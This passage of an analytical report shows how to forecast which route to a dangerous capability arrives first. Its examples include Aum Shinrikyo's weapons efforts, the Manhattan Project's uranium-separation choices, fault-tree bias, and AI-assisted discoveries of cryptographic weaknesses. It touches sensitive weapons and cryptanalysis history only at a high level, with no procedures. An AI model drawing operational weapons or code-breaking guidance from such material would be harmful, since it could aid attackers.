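B's average arrival stays at year 12 throughout. Greater uncertainty makes very early and very late arrivals more likely, but the late ones hardly affect which route is first, because A has usually arrived by then. When B does arrive first, it arrives in year 6.8 on average. Defenders who prepared for A would then face B about three years before they expected any route to arrive.

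The bell curve exaggerates how early B can arrive, and even gives it an almost 1% chance of having arrived before the forecast began. Suppose instead that B cannot arrive before year 8, because somebody has to build a plant, and that further delays average four years. B's average is still year 12. Its chance of arriving first is now 38%, slightly higher than before, but the expected first arrival is later, at year 9.5. It therefore helps to estimate a route's shortest possible time as well as the uncertainty in its date.

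### Shared bottlenecks

Multiplying the chances together assumes that the routes are independent, meaning that news about one would not change the forecast for another. Real routes are often linked. If two independent routes each have a 50% chance of succeeding by 2035, there is a 75% chance that at least one does. If both depend entirely on the same unproven technique, the chance is still only 50%.

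A shared step can also delay the first arrival without changing the order. If A and B must both finish with the same two-year step, the expected first arrival moves from year 8.8 to year 10.8, but B still arrives first 35% of the time.

Sometimes one route's failure helps another, because its staff and money move across. Iraq, for example, turned to calutrons after its reactor was bombed. A forecaster who sees a programme fail should lower the odds for that route and raise them for whatever the same people are likely to try next.

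### Estimating the date for one route

Analysts usually divide a route into steps. When the steps follow one another, their average durations add up. If the steps are also independent, so do their variances, which are the squares of the standard deviations. For example, if three steps average 2, 5 and 1 years, with standard deviations of 0.5, 3 and 0.5 years, the whole route averages 8 years, with a standard deviation of about 3.1 years. The five-year step is the bottleneck and accounts for about 95% of the variance, so there is little point in refining the other two estimates. Halving the bottleneck would save 2.5 years, compared with 1.5 years for halving both of the shorter steps.

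Some steps are bottlenecks because they fail often. If an attempt takes a year and works one time in four, the step takes four years on average. An actor who can make only two attempts has a 56% chance of never getting past it.

When steps happen in parallel, a schedule can run late even if the estimate for each step is fair. If a plant has a 50% chance of being ready by year 3, and its trained staff independently have the same chance, the chance that both are ready by then is only 25%.

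In PERT, a well-known method the US Navy developed in the 1950s, planners draw a project's steps as a network and estimate how long each will take. De Meyer, Loch and Pich (2020), in *Management of Novel Projects under Conditions of High Uncertainty*, argue from case studies that highly uncertain projects need a different approach. They warn that adding conventional risk management to these networks can create "a false confidence that all risks have been addressed". Planners can't estimate the duration of a step they haven't thought of, so step-by-step estimates for a new technology are likely to give dates that are too early and too precise.

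**Cost trends** matter when money is what holds an actor back. If costs fall at a steady rate, the wait is:

years until affordable = years for the cost to halve × log₂(cost now ÷ actor's budget)

Suppose a route costs $64 million today and the cost halves every two years. An actor with $4 million must wait eight years, or four halvings. An actor with $32 million waits two years. If the cost halves every three years instead, the poorer actor waits twelve. The calculation covers only what money can buy, so a route that needs scarce skills may stay out of reach long after its equipment becomes cheap.

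**Effort** also affects when a route arrives. Analysts can estimate how much work a route needs and how much the actor will do each year, but doubling the staff rarely halves the time. *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer, 2011), by an economist who studied the trade-off between time and cost for decades, describes three ways to shorten a project, all of which raise its cost: adding people, with diminishing returns; starting steps before earlier ones have finished; and trying several approaches at once. General Bernard Schriever, who ran the US Air Force's ballistic missile programme, told Scherer that the quickest way was also the cheapest. Scherer accepts that this can be true of very slow projects, because they keep paying overheads.

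Effort also tends to rise over time, so a constant hazard rate fits poorly. In one example, Scherer gives each approach a 5% chance of working and looks for the cheapest way to reach a 95% chance of success over six periods. The best plan is to try 6 approaches in the first period, then 7, 8, 10, 12 and 17, stopping once one works. The chance of success in each period, given that all earlier approaches failed, therefore rises from 26% in the first to 58% in the last.

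### Aum Shinrikyo and the actor's skills

An estimate made for skilled people can be badly wrong for anyone else. The cult Aum Shinrikyo had millions of dollars and educated members, but its biological weapons failed, and it then turned to sarin. Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* describes biological efforts that began in 1990 and resumed in 1992, alongside work on chemical weapons. The cult killed people with sarin more than once, most famously on the Tokyo subway in 1995.

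Skills explain much of why the chemical route worked first. The head of the biological programme had done doctoral work on viruses, but he lacked practical experience with the bacteria the cult was trying to use. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, led a study based on interviews with cult members for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. "You need to have a hands-on feel for growing bacteria in a lab," he said at the study's launch, according to CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011). With chemical weapons, he thought, people with suitable training could follow a recipe. Ranking the cult's options by how many people each weapon might kill would probably have put biology first.

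Bleek thinks later obstacles would have stopped the cult even if it had overcome the one that probably stopped it. In a hypothetical route with four steps, each with a 30% chance of success, the overall chance of success is 0.8%. Making one step certain raises that only to 2.7%. A forecaster who hears that a group has solved its main problem therefore still has to ask about the remaining ones.

The cult's chemical and biological routes were also linked, in that one event delayed both. After police arrested three of its leaders in 1990 over a land purchase, the cult expected a raid and dismantled both its chemical and its biological facilities.

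Aum is a single, unusual case. Bleek, who worked on the early stages of Danzig's study, cautions against generalising from it and attributes the cult's failure as much to bungling as to the difficulty of the task. The routes might have come in a different order for a group with an experienced bacteriologist.

### The Manhattan Project's choice of methods

The American atomic bomb project, later called the Manhattan Project, had to forecast which of its own routes would work first. In November 1941 a committee of the National Academy of Sciences (1941) reported that two methods of separating uranium-235, the centrifuge and gaseous diffusion, seemed "definitely adequate". It thought other methods might prove better but were less ready for engineers. It expected bombs within three or four years if every possible effort was made.

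The date was right, as the United States tested its first bomb three years and eight months later. But that bomb contained plutonium, and the committee had been reporting on uranium-235. According to *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the official account published in 1945, organisers gave the committee's chairman, the physicist Arthur Compton, permission to explore plutonium production "as an afterthought" a month after the committee's report.

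Many American scientists thought the centrifuge was the best hope for separating uranium. The Department of Energy's *Centrifuges* records that Compton's committee considered it further advanced than gaseous diffusion. British scientists were doubtful, because it needed precision machinery that existed only as a laboratory instrument. The Americans gave more weight to the method's progress so far, while the British, who were right for the purposes of the war, gave more weight to the hardest remaining step.

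In January 1942 the project's scientists estimated when each method would produce results. Smyth calls these forecasts "no more than guesses". By 14 May, James Conant, the chemist who oversaw the work, considered five methods about equally likely to succeed: the centrifuge, gaseous diffusion, electromagnetic separation, and two kinds of reactor for making plutonium. Taking all five into production would cost about $500 million, but he feared that dropping any one could cause a serious delay.

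Conant met the heads of the research programmes on 23 May. They could not identify a clear front-runner, so they recommended pursuing every method, according to the Atomic Archive's *Continuing Efforts on Isotope Separation*. This makes sense when the methods have equal odds. If each of five methods had an independent 40% chance of working in time, pursuing one would give a 40% chance of a bomb and pursuing all five would give 92%. Conant was also motivated by a worry that scientists whose methods lost out would complain publicly, according to Hershberg's *Conant & the Bomb*.

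Conant used similar reasoning about Germany. Since several methods looked workable, he thought it very likely that German scientists would eventually succeed with one of them. "Three months' delay might be fatal," he wrote. His argument was sound but incomplete, because a workable method brings a bomb closer only if somebody puts in the effort. Conant knew little about how hard Germany was trying, and Germany never built a bomb.

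### The favourite changes again

The centrifuge did badly over the summer of 1942. The Department of Energy records that the experimental machine achieved only 60% of the predicted separation, so even a small plant might need 25,000 centrifuges instead of 6,000. A full-scale model kept breaking down. On 12 November the committee in charge of the project approved full-scale plants for gaseous diffusion and electromagnetic separation, and reduced the centrifuge to limited research. General Leslie Groves, the project's army commander, ended that research in January 1944.

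By then Ernest Lawrence's group at Berkeley had made electromagnetic separation the leading method. The scientists' executive committee considered spending everything on it until Conant talked them out of it, according to the Atomic Archive's *Isotope Separation Methods*. Work on gaseous diffusion continued, even though its developers had not yet produced any uranium-235 and might not have a reliable barrier before the war ended.

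A panel of industrial engineers then reviewed the methods and ranked them differently. *Report on Present Status and Future Program on Atomic Fission Bombs* (Bush, 1942), written that December by Vannevar Bush, the head of the government's wartime research, summarizes their conclusions. They thought gaseous diffusion had the best overall chance of success, but that the pile, despite its many uncertainties, might deliver first. They thought electromagnetic separation, the leader a month earlier, would be practical only if each unit's capacity rose about fivefold. Their ranking illustrates the same point as routes A and B, that the most dependable method need not be the one most likely to arrive first.

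| Method | Nov 1941 | May 1942 | Mid-Nov 1942 | Dec 1942 | Use in 1945 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centrifuge | Favoured | Equal | Dropped from production plans | Limited research | None |
| Gaseous diffusion | Favoured | Equal | Kept, with doubts | Best overall chance | Middle stage for the Hiroshima uranium |
| Electromagnetic | Not a favourite | Equal | In the lead | Impractical at current capacity | Final stage for the Hiroshima uranium |
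| Plutonium pile | Outside the committee's task | Equal | Promising; Conant doubtful | Possibly earliest | First test and Nagasaki |
| Thermal diffusion | Not a favourite | Not on the list | Already judged too slow | Outside the project | First stage for the Hiroshima uranium |

Each ranking had technical reasons behind it, but none lasted long. When the favourite changes every few months, the forecaster should keep the probabilities fairly close together, however confident the latest experts are. The project's leaders hedged reasonably well. In June 1942 they had hoped to narrow four methods to one or two within six months, but in December they kept three because narrowing further did not seem safe. The centrifuge, which they had dropped, later became the preferred method of poorer countries.

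### Delays that hit every method

Some problems affected the dates for all the methods, so working on several gave no protection against them. Between June and December 1942, physicists raised their estimate of the material needed for an efficient bomb to about two and a half times the earlier figure or more. Bush explained that this greatly increased the programme's cost, because producing a succession of bombs now required larger plants.

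The methods also competed for the same workers and materials. In *Interview with Dr. James Conant* (Groueff, 1965), Conant remembered little about the meetings but did recall the struggle over priorities, which he called "the big problem". Groves could build the plants only by taking labour and supplies from other urgent war work. When Groueff showed him a forecast of July 1944, Conant said it "was wrong by a year".

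By December 1942 the forecast had become more cautious. Assuming the project got the highest priorities, Bush gave an "extremely small" chance that production would reach about a bomb a month before June 1944, a "somewhat better" chance before January 1945, and a "good chance" by the middle of 1945. The first test came in July 1945, so the forecast was close, but nobody can score it properly because Bush did not put numbers on the chances and was forecasting monthly production rather than a first test.

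### Routes that combine methods

Thermal diffusion, which separates uranium isotopes using a temperature difference, was not among Conant's five methods. Bush and Conant had received reports on it in the summer of 1942 and concluded that it would take too long to contribute much. The physicist Philip Abelson continued the work for the navy. Reviewers reconsidered it in 1943 and advised against treating it as a replacement for gaseous diffusion.

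In April 1944, with both large uranium plants in trouble, J. Robert Oppenheimer suggested using Abelson's thermal diffusion method to enrich uranium slightly, so that the electromagnetic plant could start from better material. Groves saw the value of the idea and gave a contractor ninety days to bring a plant into operation, according to the Department of Energy's *The Navy and Thermal Diffusion*. The reviewers may well have been right that thermal diffusion could not replace another method, but Oppenheimer was proposing it as a supplement.

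Once all three plants were running, uranium passed through them in sequence. According to the National Park Service's *Enriching Uranium*, thermal diffusion raised the uranium-235 share to as much as 0.9%, gaseous diffusion raised it to as much as 23% as more of that plant opened, and the calutrons raised it to as much as 90%. So no single method on the 1942 list produced the uranium in the Hiroshima bomb.

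Thermal diffusion probably made only a small difference. Early in 1945, it and gaseous diffusion were still supplying only small amounts of enriched uranium, and the final calutrons also took partly enriched uranium from other calutrons, according to the Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. Abelson himself estimated that his method shortened the war by seven days, as the Nuclear Museum's *Manhattan Project Spotlight* reports. He had reason to be generous to it, so the true figure may be smaller. Even so, people had twice passed over a method that then took only months to put to use.

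A list of separate routes will miss combinations like this one. Four methods give four routes if each works alone, but 64 if any of them can follow any other in a sequence without repeats. Most of the 64 would be useless, and forecasters don't need to estimate dates for them all. For each method that seems too weak, they only need to ask whether it could do one stage well and whether another method would benefit from its output. For instance, Albright's dates for Iraq's calutrons were about a year earlier if Iraq could start from partly enriched uranium.

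A useful combination of methods should get its own entry in the forecast, because each method has to do less and the combination can arrive before any of them could do the whole job alone. But its date depends on the same plants and people as the separate routes, so the forecaster cannot treat it as independent of them in the formula.

### When parallel development pays

In 1961 the economist Richard Nelson argued that pursuing several methods at once can save time and sometimes even money, although most of the work will not contribute to the winning method. Scherer reproduces his example, in which an air force wants a new fighter aircraft. Each prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months to build and test. There is a 40% chance that the design turns out to be good and needs another $50 million and 20 months. Otherwise it is poor and needs another $100 million and 50 months. The air force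 can build several prototypes at once and develop the best one.

With one prototype, the expected cost is 10 + 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 100, or $90 million. With two, the chance that both designs are poor is 0.6 × 0.6, or 36%, so the expected cost is 20 + 0.64 × 50 + 0.36 × 100, or $88 million, which is $2 million less even after paying for the extra prototype. The last column below adds Nelson's assumed cost of $1 million for each month of waiting.

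| Strategy | Expected cost | Expected time | Cost including delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prototype | $90.0 million | 58.0 months | $148.0 million |
| Two at once | $88.0 million | 50.8 months | $138.8 million |
| Three at once | $90.8 million | 46.5 months | $137.3 million |
| Four at once | $96.5 million | 43.9 months | $140.4 million |
| Five at once | $103.9 million | 42.3 months | $146.2 million |
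| Up to three, one after another | $80.4 million | 65.7 months | $146.1 million |

On these figures, building three prototypes at once is the best choice. If each month of delay cost $5 million instead, the best number would be five. Scherer added the bottom row because Nelson had left out the option of trying designs in turn. Trying them in turn is the slowest strategy, but also the cheapest if time doesn't matter.

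The argument has limits. In an earlier version for RAND, *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, Nelson (1959) thought parallel work was most clearly worthwhile when the technical advance is large, nobody knows which approach is best, and prototypes are cheap compared with the whole system. The Manhattan Project met the first two conditions. But it continued with several methods after the cheap early stage and built enormous plants for them, which made sense only because its leaders believed that a delay of a few months could lose them the war.

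They spent both money and effort on it, and some of the effort was wasted. Smyth judged that a large share of the results from research for the plutonium plant between late 1942 and late 1944 would never serve their original purpose.

A forecaster can use Nelson's reasoning to predict how an actor will behave. A rich government in a hurry will probably pursue several routes at once, so the capability is likely to come sooner and it is harder to predict which route will arrive first. A small group may have to try one route at a time. In the example with three hazard rates, an actor who can pursue only the favourite waits 10 years on average instead of 5, but the forecaster then knows which route to watch.

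## Leaving room for routes nobody has listed

No list of routes is complete, so forecasters add an "anything else" entry for routes they have not thought of. Deciding how much probability to give this entry is hard, and most people give it too little, even after being told that the list has gaps.

### The car that wouldn't start

In 1978 the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein tested whether people notice what is missing from a fault tree. They showed college students a tree of reasons a car might fail to start. The full tree had six named branches, such as battery and ignition faults, plus a seventh for "all other problems". Two other groups saw trees with three of the six named branches removed. Each student estimated how many of every 100 starting failures came from each branch. The instructions warned all the students that the named branches were probably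 incomplete.

Students with a pruned tree should have moved the probability of the missing branches into "all other problems". *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) gives the results for the students and for professional mechanics, who averaged about 15 years' experience. The last column shows how much of the missing probability people moved there.

| Group | Branches removed | "All other" should be | "All other" as judged | Share moved |
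|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 46.8% | 14.0% | 16% |
| 26 students | Battery, fuel, engine | 61.1% | 22.7% | 28% |
| 16 mechanics | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 44.1% | 21.5% | 41% |

Slovic and colleagues call the mechanics almost as insensitive to the gaps as the students. That seems a little harsh, since the mechanics moved 41% of the missing probability, compared with 16% for students with the same tree, but the groups were small. In a later study, *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, people who knew more about the subject were also less biased but still adjusted too little. So consulting experts helps, but their figure for "anything else" will probably still be too low.

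In a second experiment, people who saw a pruned tree also thought the car was less likely to fail at all. If the same happens with routes, a short list will make the capability look further away and the listed routes look more important than they are.

The error may be a different size in forecasts of technical routes. It could be smaller, because the experimenters removed branches that accounted for about 40% to 50% of failures, whereas a forecaster who has searched carefully should mostly be missing less likely routes. But it could also be larger, because most drivers have heard of ignition trouble and could have remembered it, while a forecaster cannot remember a route that has not been invented.

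### Why a vague entry gets too little

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler offered an explanation in *Support Theory* (1994). They proposed that people judge descriptions of events and not the events themselves. Each description has some support, which is roughly the strength of the evidence that it brings to mind. The judged probability of A, when the alternative is B, is A's share of the total support:

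> P(A rather than B) = s(A) ÷ [s(A) + s(B)]

Splitting a description into named parts usually increases its support, s, even though the event stays the same. If A consists of A₁ and A₂, then s(A) ≤ s(A₁) + s(A₂). People think of particular things that break when they read "ignition faults", but very little comes to mind when they read "all other problems".

The car experiment illustrates this. Students with the full tree gave the battery 26.4%, fuel 19.3% and the engine 7.6%, and those figures can serve as the support for each branch. If "all other problems" has a support of only 8.7 on the same scale, the total is 62, and the predicted shares are 43% for the battery, 31% for fuel, 12% for the engine and 14% for everything else. Students with the first pruned tree gave the same answers, to the nearest per cent. The 8.7 is chosen to fit, but the other three shares follow from it. The causes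 it covers received 46.8 when they were named. The calculation fits the second pruned tree less well, predicting 29% for ignition when students gave it 34%.

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested two explanations besides the difficulty of thinking of missing causes. People may be unsure what each branch covers, so they count a missing cause under a branch that is still there. They may also trust whoever drew the tree to have included everything important, as readers of an official list of routes might.

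A forecaster can counteract the bias by splitting "anything else" into kinds of surprise, such as an abandoned method, a combination of methods, a technique borrowed from another field, or theft. But splitting can also push the figure too high. In the original car study, *Fault Trees* (1978, reprinted in 2012), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein found that splitting one branch into two made it seem more important.

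Another check is to ask one group for the chance that a listed route comes first and a second group for the chance that an unlisted one does. Support theory implies that the two answers will add up to 100%. In *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, Idson, Krantz and colleagues found totals both above and below 100%, so a mismatch is a sign that the wording is affecting the answers. None of these checks shows the right figure, though. To find it, forecasters need evidence from outside their own judgement.

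### Counting past surprises

A forecaster can estimate the chance that the first route will be an unlisted one by using a reference class, a set of earlier cases that resemble the present one. For each case, the forecaster finds a list of routes that somebody wrote beforehand and checks whether it included the route that came first. If that route was missing from 2 of 10 lists, 20% is a reasonable starting estimate, but with so few cases the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3% to 56%.

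The number of surprises also depends on which list the forecaster uses. The American committee's report of November 1941 omitted the plutonium route to the first atomic bomb, but James Conant's list of May 1942 included it, so the Manhattan Project counts as a surprise only under the earlier list. Iraq's calutrons would not count as a surprise, because specialists had listed the method, even though they dismissed it.

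Famous cases give a misleadingly high figure because historians write more about surprises than about expected outcomes. It is better to collect the old lists first, such as every official forecast of a certain kind from one decade, and only then look up what happened.

### The Good-Turing estimate

Alan Turing devised another method during his wartime codebreaking, and his colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953. It estimates the chance that the next observation will be of a kind that nobody has seen before:

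> chance of a new kind ≈ number of kinds seen exactly once ÷ total number of observations

This works because an observation would be new to someone who had seen all the others only if its kind appeared once. The share of such observations is therefore a fair guide to how often new kinds appear.

Suppose a forecaster collects 40 past cases in which someone got into an encrypted system (the figures here are invented). Twelve involved stolen keys, nine software errors, six weak random numbers, four bribed staff and three outdated algorithms. The other six each involved a method seen in no other case. The estimated chance that the next case will involve a new method is 6 ÷ 40, or 15%.

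If the next case uses a new route, the estimate rises to 7 ÷ 41, or 17%. If it repeats one of the six routes seen only once, the estimate falls to 5 ÷ 41, or 12%. Discovering a new route is therefore evidence that more remain to be found, though many people would expect the opposite because the list feels more complete with each addition.

The method assumes that observations are independent draws from one fixed pool, as when a naturalist catches butterflies in the same forest every day. This assumption fails for technologies because attackers copy whatever worked last time, defenders close it off, and a new tool can add several kinds of attack to the pool at once. An estimate from older cases will probably be too low when tools are changing quickly.

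The estimate also depends on how finely the forecaster sorts the cases. Grouping the six oddities into two broad kinds of three each would reduce it to zero. Treating the three outdated algorithms as three different kinds would raise it to 9 ÷ 40, or about 23%. The forecaster should therefore choose the categories before counting, then try a second set to see how much the estimate changes.

### How reactor analysts allow for gaps

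Nuclear engineers have the same problem with accidents. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1975 Reactor Safety Study was the first large-scale use of fault trees to estimate the chance of a catastrophe in a complex system. Analysts estimate the chance of each sequence of failures they have identified and add the results, so the total leaves out any sequence they have missed.

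A fire at the Browns Ferry reactor in Alabama showed how easily designers can miss a route to failure. The plant had five emergency systems for cooling the core, which were meant to be independent. But their electrical cables ran close together, and a single fire damaged all five systems, as Slovic and colleagues recount. Multiplying five small chances of failure would have made losing all five look almost impossible.

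In 1978 a review committee concluded that the Reactor Safety Study's error bands were too narrow, adding, "We cannot say by how much." The committee's reasons included thin data and poor statistics as well as missing accident sequences.

When there is a record of past failures of the whole system, analysts can compare the total risk they estimated from listed causes with the historical failure rate, which also reflects causes that nobody listed. Slovic and colleagues report that about 1 in 300 new dams fails when its reservoir is first filled. If the fault tree for a typical new dam gives a total of only 1 in 1,000, then 70% of the historical rate must come from causes that the tree omits or underestimates. This comparison works well for dams, but most dangerous capabilities have few or no precedents.

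Reactor designers also build safety margins and several layers of protection into the plant itself, so that the reactor can survive some faults the analysts did not foresee.

Jackson and colleagues think these methods need major changes to suit AI well, because they assume that analysts can identify most kinds of failure in advance. A general-purpose system in an open-ended setting can fail, or help someone do harm, in far more ways than a reactor component can. Jackson and colleagues describe a newer framework in which assessors work systematically through a system's capabilities, knowledge and possible effects instead of starting from familiar scenarios. This should leave fewer routes unlisted, but some will remain.

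### What the entry does to the date

The previous section's example had three listed routes with hazard rates of 0.10, 0.06 and 0.04 a year, or 0.20 in total. Suppose the forecaster adds 0.05 for all unlisted routes. The total becomes 0.25, so the chance that an unlisted route arrives first is 0.05 ÷ 0.25, or 20%. The expected wait for the first arrival falls from 1 ÷ 0.20, or 5 years, to 1 ÷ 0.25, or 4 years.

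| Unlisted hazard rate | Chance that an unlisted route is first | Favourite's chance | Expected first arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 50% | 5.0 years |
| 0.02 | 9% | 45% | 4.5 years |
| 0.05 | 20% | 40% | 4.0 years |
| 0.10 | 33% | 33% | 3.3 years |

Past surprises and the Good-Turing method both give a share, which the forecaster can convert into a hazard rate:

> unlisted rate = listed rate × share ÷ (1 − share)

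With a listed rate of 0.20, the 15% share from the encryption example gives an unlisted rate of about 0.035.

If the forecaster estimated each listed route's rate separately, adding an entry for unlisted routes should move the date earlier than 5 years, because an extra way to succeed does not slow the others down. Trimming the listed routes from 50%, 30% and 20% to 40%, 24% and 16% and leaving the date at 5 years is correct only if the 0.20 came from a record of all arrivals, which already includes the surprises. The calculation of the earlier date also assumes that the unlisted routes are independent of the listed ones. If they need the same scarce material, the date will move by less.

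### Forecasts of broken encryption

Cryptography is a current example of forecasters concentrating on one route. Secure websites and messages depend on public-key cryptography, which lets strangers agree on a secret or check a signature. RSA, one of the oldest such systems, is secure only as long as nobody can factor a certain very large number into the two primes that were multiplied to make it. Elliptic-curve cryptography, its main alternative, depends on a different hard problem. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a sufficiently large quantum computer, a machine that calculates with quantum states, could solve both problems quickly.

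Forecasters have mostly asked when somebody will build that machine. The Global Risk Institute, for example, regularly asks specialists how likely it is that, by each of several future dates, a quantum computer will be able to break RSA with a 2048-bit key within 24 hours. Even accurate answers could be a poor guide to how long RSA will last, because the question leaves out every other way of breaking it.

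Organisations planned their move to post-quantum cryptography around the same threat. This type of cryptography uses problems that should be hard for quantum computers too. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had set a deadline of 1 January 2027 under its rules for national security systems. *NSA Announcement to Accelerate Move to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Kelley, 2026), a database specialist's blog post, gives 2029 as the earlier forecast for the wider switch.

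### Faster use of a known method

Ordinary computers can factor RSA numbers too, if the numbers are small enough. In 2020 researchers used them to factor an 829-bit number from a public RSA challenge. Faster programs and more machines can extend the same method to larger numbers without new mathematics.

Forecasters can estimate how far that might go. The method, the number field sieve, is the best published one for factoring such large numbers. By the standard approximation for its running time, factoring a 1024-bit number takes about 200 times as much work as factoring an 829-bit one. The US government's standards body stopped allowing new signatures with 1024-bit keys after 2013. But a 2048-bit number, a common key size today, would take roughly 200 billion times as much work as an 829-bit one, and better software and more hardware will not close that gap soon.

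### New attacks

A new attack can close such a gap suddenly by reducing the work needed. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described two such attacks, which researchers had found using the model Mythos Preview. Neither affected any system in use.

One attack was on HAWK, a proposed post-quantum digital signature scheme. Experts had reviewed HAWK for more than two years, and the model found the attack in 60 hours at a cost of about $100,000, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says its Mythos model found vulnerabilities in cryptographic algorithms*. The researcher working with the model was not a specialist in that branch of cryptography and mostly managed the project. The attack uses a symmetry in HAWK's mathematics that nobody had noticed. CyberScoop reported that it halves the effective strength of a key, so keys would have to double in size to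 stay as secure. One AI agent had tried to dismiss the idea as infeasible before another made it work.

The other attack was against a weakened, seven-round version of AES, the most widely used cipher for encrypting data with a shared key. Full AES scrambles data in at least ten rounds, but researchers often study versions with fewer. The new attack is 200 to 800 times faster, according to The Quantum Insider's *AI Finds New Weaknesses in Cryptographic Algorithms, Anthropic Says* (2026), but it does not break the full cipher.

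Outsiders could check the first result, the HAWK attack, much more easily than the second. The blog post *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) explains that the HAWK attack takes only a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme, so anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers the key. The second attack is faster than earlier ones but still impractical, so nobody can check it by running it. A computer-checked proof helps, but experts still have to make sure it proves the right statement.

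### The December disclosures

On 2 December the NSA told operators of national security systems to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, explaining that AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries affecting some systems in use. Three days later, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so they have existed for as long as the systems have.

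The companies have not published the attacks, their methods or exactly when they found them. Paoletto notes in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* that the NSA did not name the affected systems. Soghoian (2026) writes in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that, as he understands it, those who know the details are sworn to secrecy. The clearest public hint came from Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, who had been briefed. Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, quotes his advice to assume that the problem concerns anything using RSA or elliptic curves. This advice is useful for deciding what to replace, but it does not establish how badly RSA or elliptic-curve cryptography is damaged.

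Anthropic and OpenAI state that the findings do not affect the post-quantum standards of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and pose no immediate danger to the public. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that American agencies also saw no "immediate and widespread threat". The findings are unrelated to the papers that Anthropic published on 30 November about lattices, the mathematical structures behind several post-quantum schemes.

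A forecaster should not yet record this as a first arrival. Finding a weakness is different from being able to read other people's messages, and Geller (2026) reports in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* that experts had seen no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. But the disclosures are reason enough to expect a break sooner. Anthropic and OpenAI, which know what the weaknesses are, have moved up the migration of their own systems from several years away to the first half of 2027.

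Cryptographers have always known that somebody might find a better attack on RSA, but the quantum surveys left that possibility out. AI has since made the search for such attacks much faster and cheaper, so forecasters should now list "a new mathematical attack found with AI" as a separate route, with a hazard rate that rises as models improve. They should still keep some probability for "anything else", since finding one neglected route doesn't mean there are no others.

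### Does the entry help anyone decide what to do?

Critics can fairly object that a large "anything else" entry does not help anyone decide what to do. Inspectors cannot visit a plant of an unknown kind, and engineers cannot patch an unknown flaw. The entry can also become an excuse to stop looking for specific routes. A forecaster who gives it 60% has said very little about which route will come first, and would do better to search for more.

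Even a moderate entry for unlisted routes can change a decision. Suppose defenders can afford either a specialised defence that stops 90% of attempts by the third-ranked route or a general one that stops 17% of attempts by any route. If the list is complete and the third route has a 20% share of the risk, the specialised defence removes 18% of the total risk, slightly more than the general one. If unlisted routes have a 20% share, the third route's share falls to 16%. The specialised defence then removes only about 14% of the total, less than the 17% the general one removes.

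The entry for everything else also affects when to act. Adversaries are already storing encrypted messages to read later, according to the NSA advisory that Tsai reproduces, so anyone whose secret must last ten years has to worry about a break by any route in that time. If the hazard rate for quantum computers is 0.04 a year, the chance of a break within ten years is 33%. Adding 0.01 for everything else raises it to 39%. The secret's owner can use that figure to decide whether to switch early, without knowing what the other routes are.

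How organisations switch algorithms also matters. HAWK was itself a candidate to replace vulnerable signature algorithms, so an organisation that builds everything around one new algorithm could find itself vulnerable again. Otto reports that the NSA also wants operators to build "crypto-agility", the ability to replace an algorithm without rebuilding the systems that use it. An organisation with this ability can respond to a new attack whether it comes from a quantum computer, an AI model or a human mathematician.

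## Asking forecasters, testing them and scoring the answer

Most of the numbers in a route forecast come from people's judgement, because there is no data on the hazard rate of a technology that does not exist yet. Such judgements can rarely be checked, but two sets of forecasts in biology can. In 2025 one panel predicted when AI would match top virologists on a test, and AI did so years earlier than most of the panel expected. Another panel that year predicted how much AI would help novices in a laboratory, and it helped them much less than the panel expected.

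### Ways of asking

Researchers at RAND developed the Delphi method in the 1950s to collect a group's judgments without holding a meeting. Each expert answers alone. An organiser then sends everyone the anonymous answers and the reasons for them, and the experts revise their own answers, usually over two or three rounds. This stops a famous or loud member from swaying the rest, and it brings out facts that only one person knew. The method suits questions where experts disagree about a bottleneck and need to find out why. But people also move towards the middle simply because others are there, so a narrower range of answers in the last round may not be more accurate. The organiser should keep the first answers for comparison.

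Organisers can also ask superforecasters instead of specialists. The Good Judgment Project, a research programme that ran forecasting tournaments, gave that name to the top 2% of its forecasters. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* reports a correlation of 0.65 between forecasters' accuracy in one year and the next, so their success was not mostly luck. Panels of superforecasters work best on questions with a clear deadline and past cases to compare with. They are less useful for listing routes, because that takes technical knowledge.

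It is unclear whether superforecasters are more accurate than experts. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* found only one study that compared a crowd of each, an unpublished one in which the forecasters had an advantage of about 3%. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on long-term risks with 169 superforecasters and experts. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups about equally accurate on the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, which covered three years at most. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* leaves open whether people who forecast well over such short periods also do so over five to eight years, which is closer to what a route forecast needs.

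Conditional questions ask for the chance of one event if another happens, such as the chance of an epidemic in 2028 if AI passes a certain virology test in 2026. They help locate a disagreement, because two people may agree about what passing the test would mean and differ only about when it will happen. Officials can also use the answers to judge in advance how seriously to take the news. However, nobody can score the answer unless the condition comes true. The answer also reflects other changes that tend to accompany the condition. If AI passes the virology test early, it has probably become better at many other things too, and those could raise the risk even if the virology skill did not.

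### A test passed five years early

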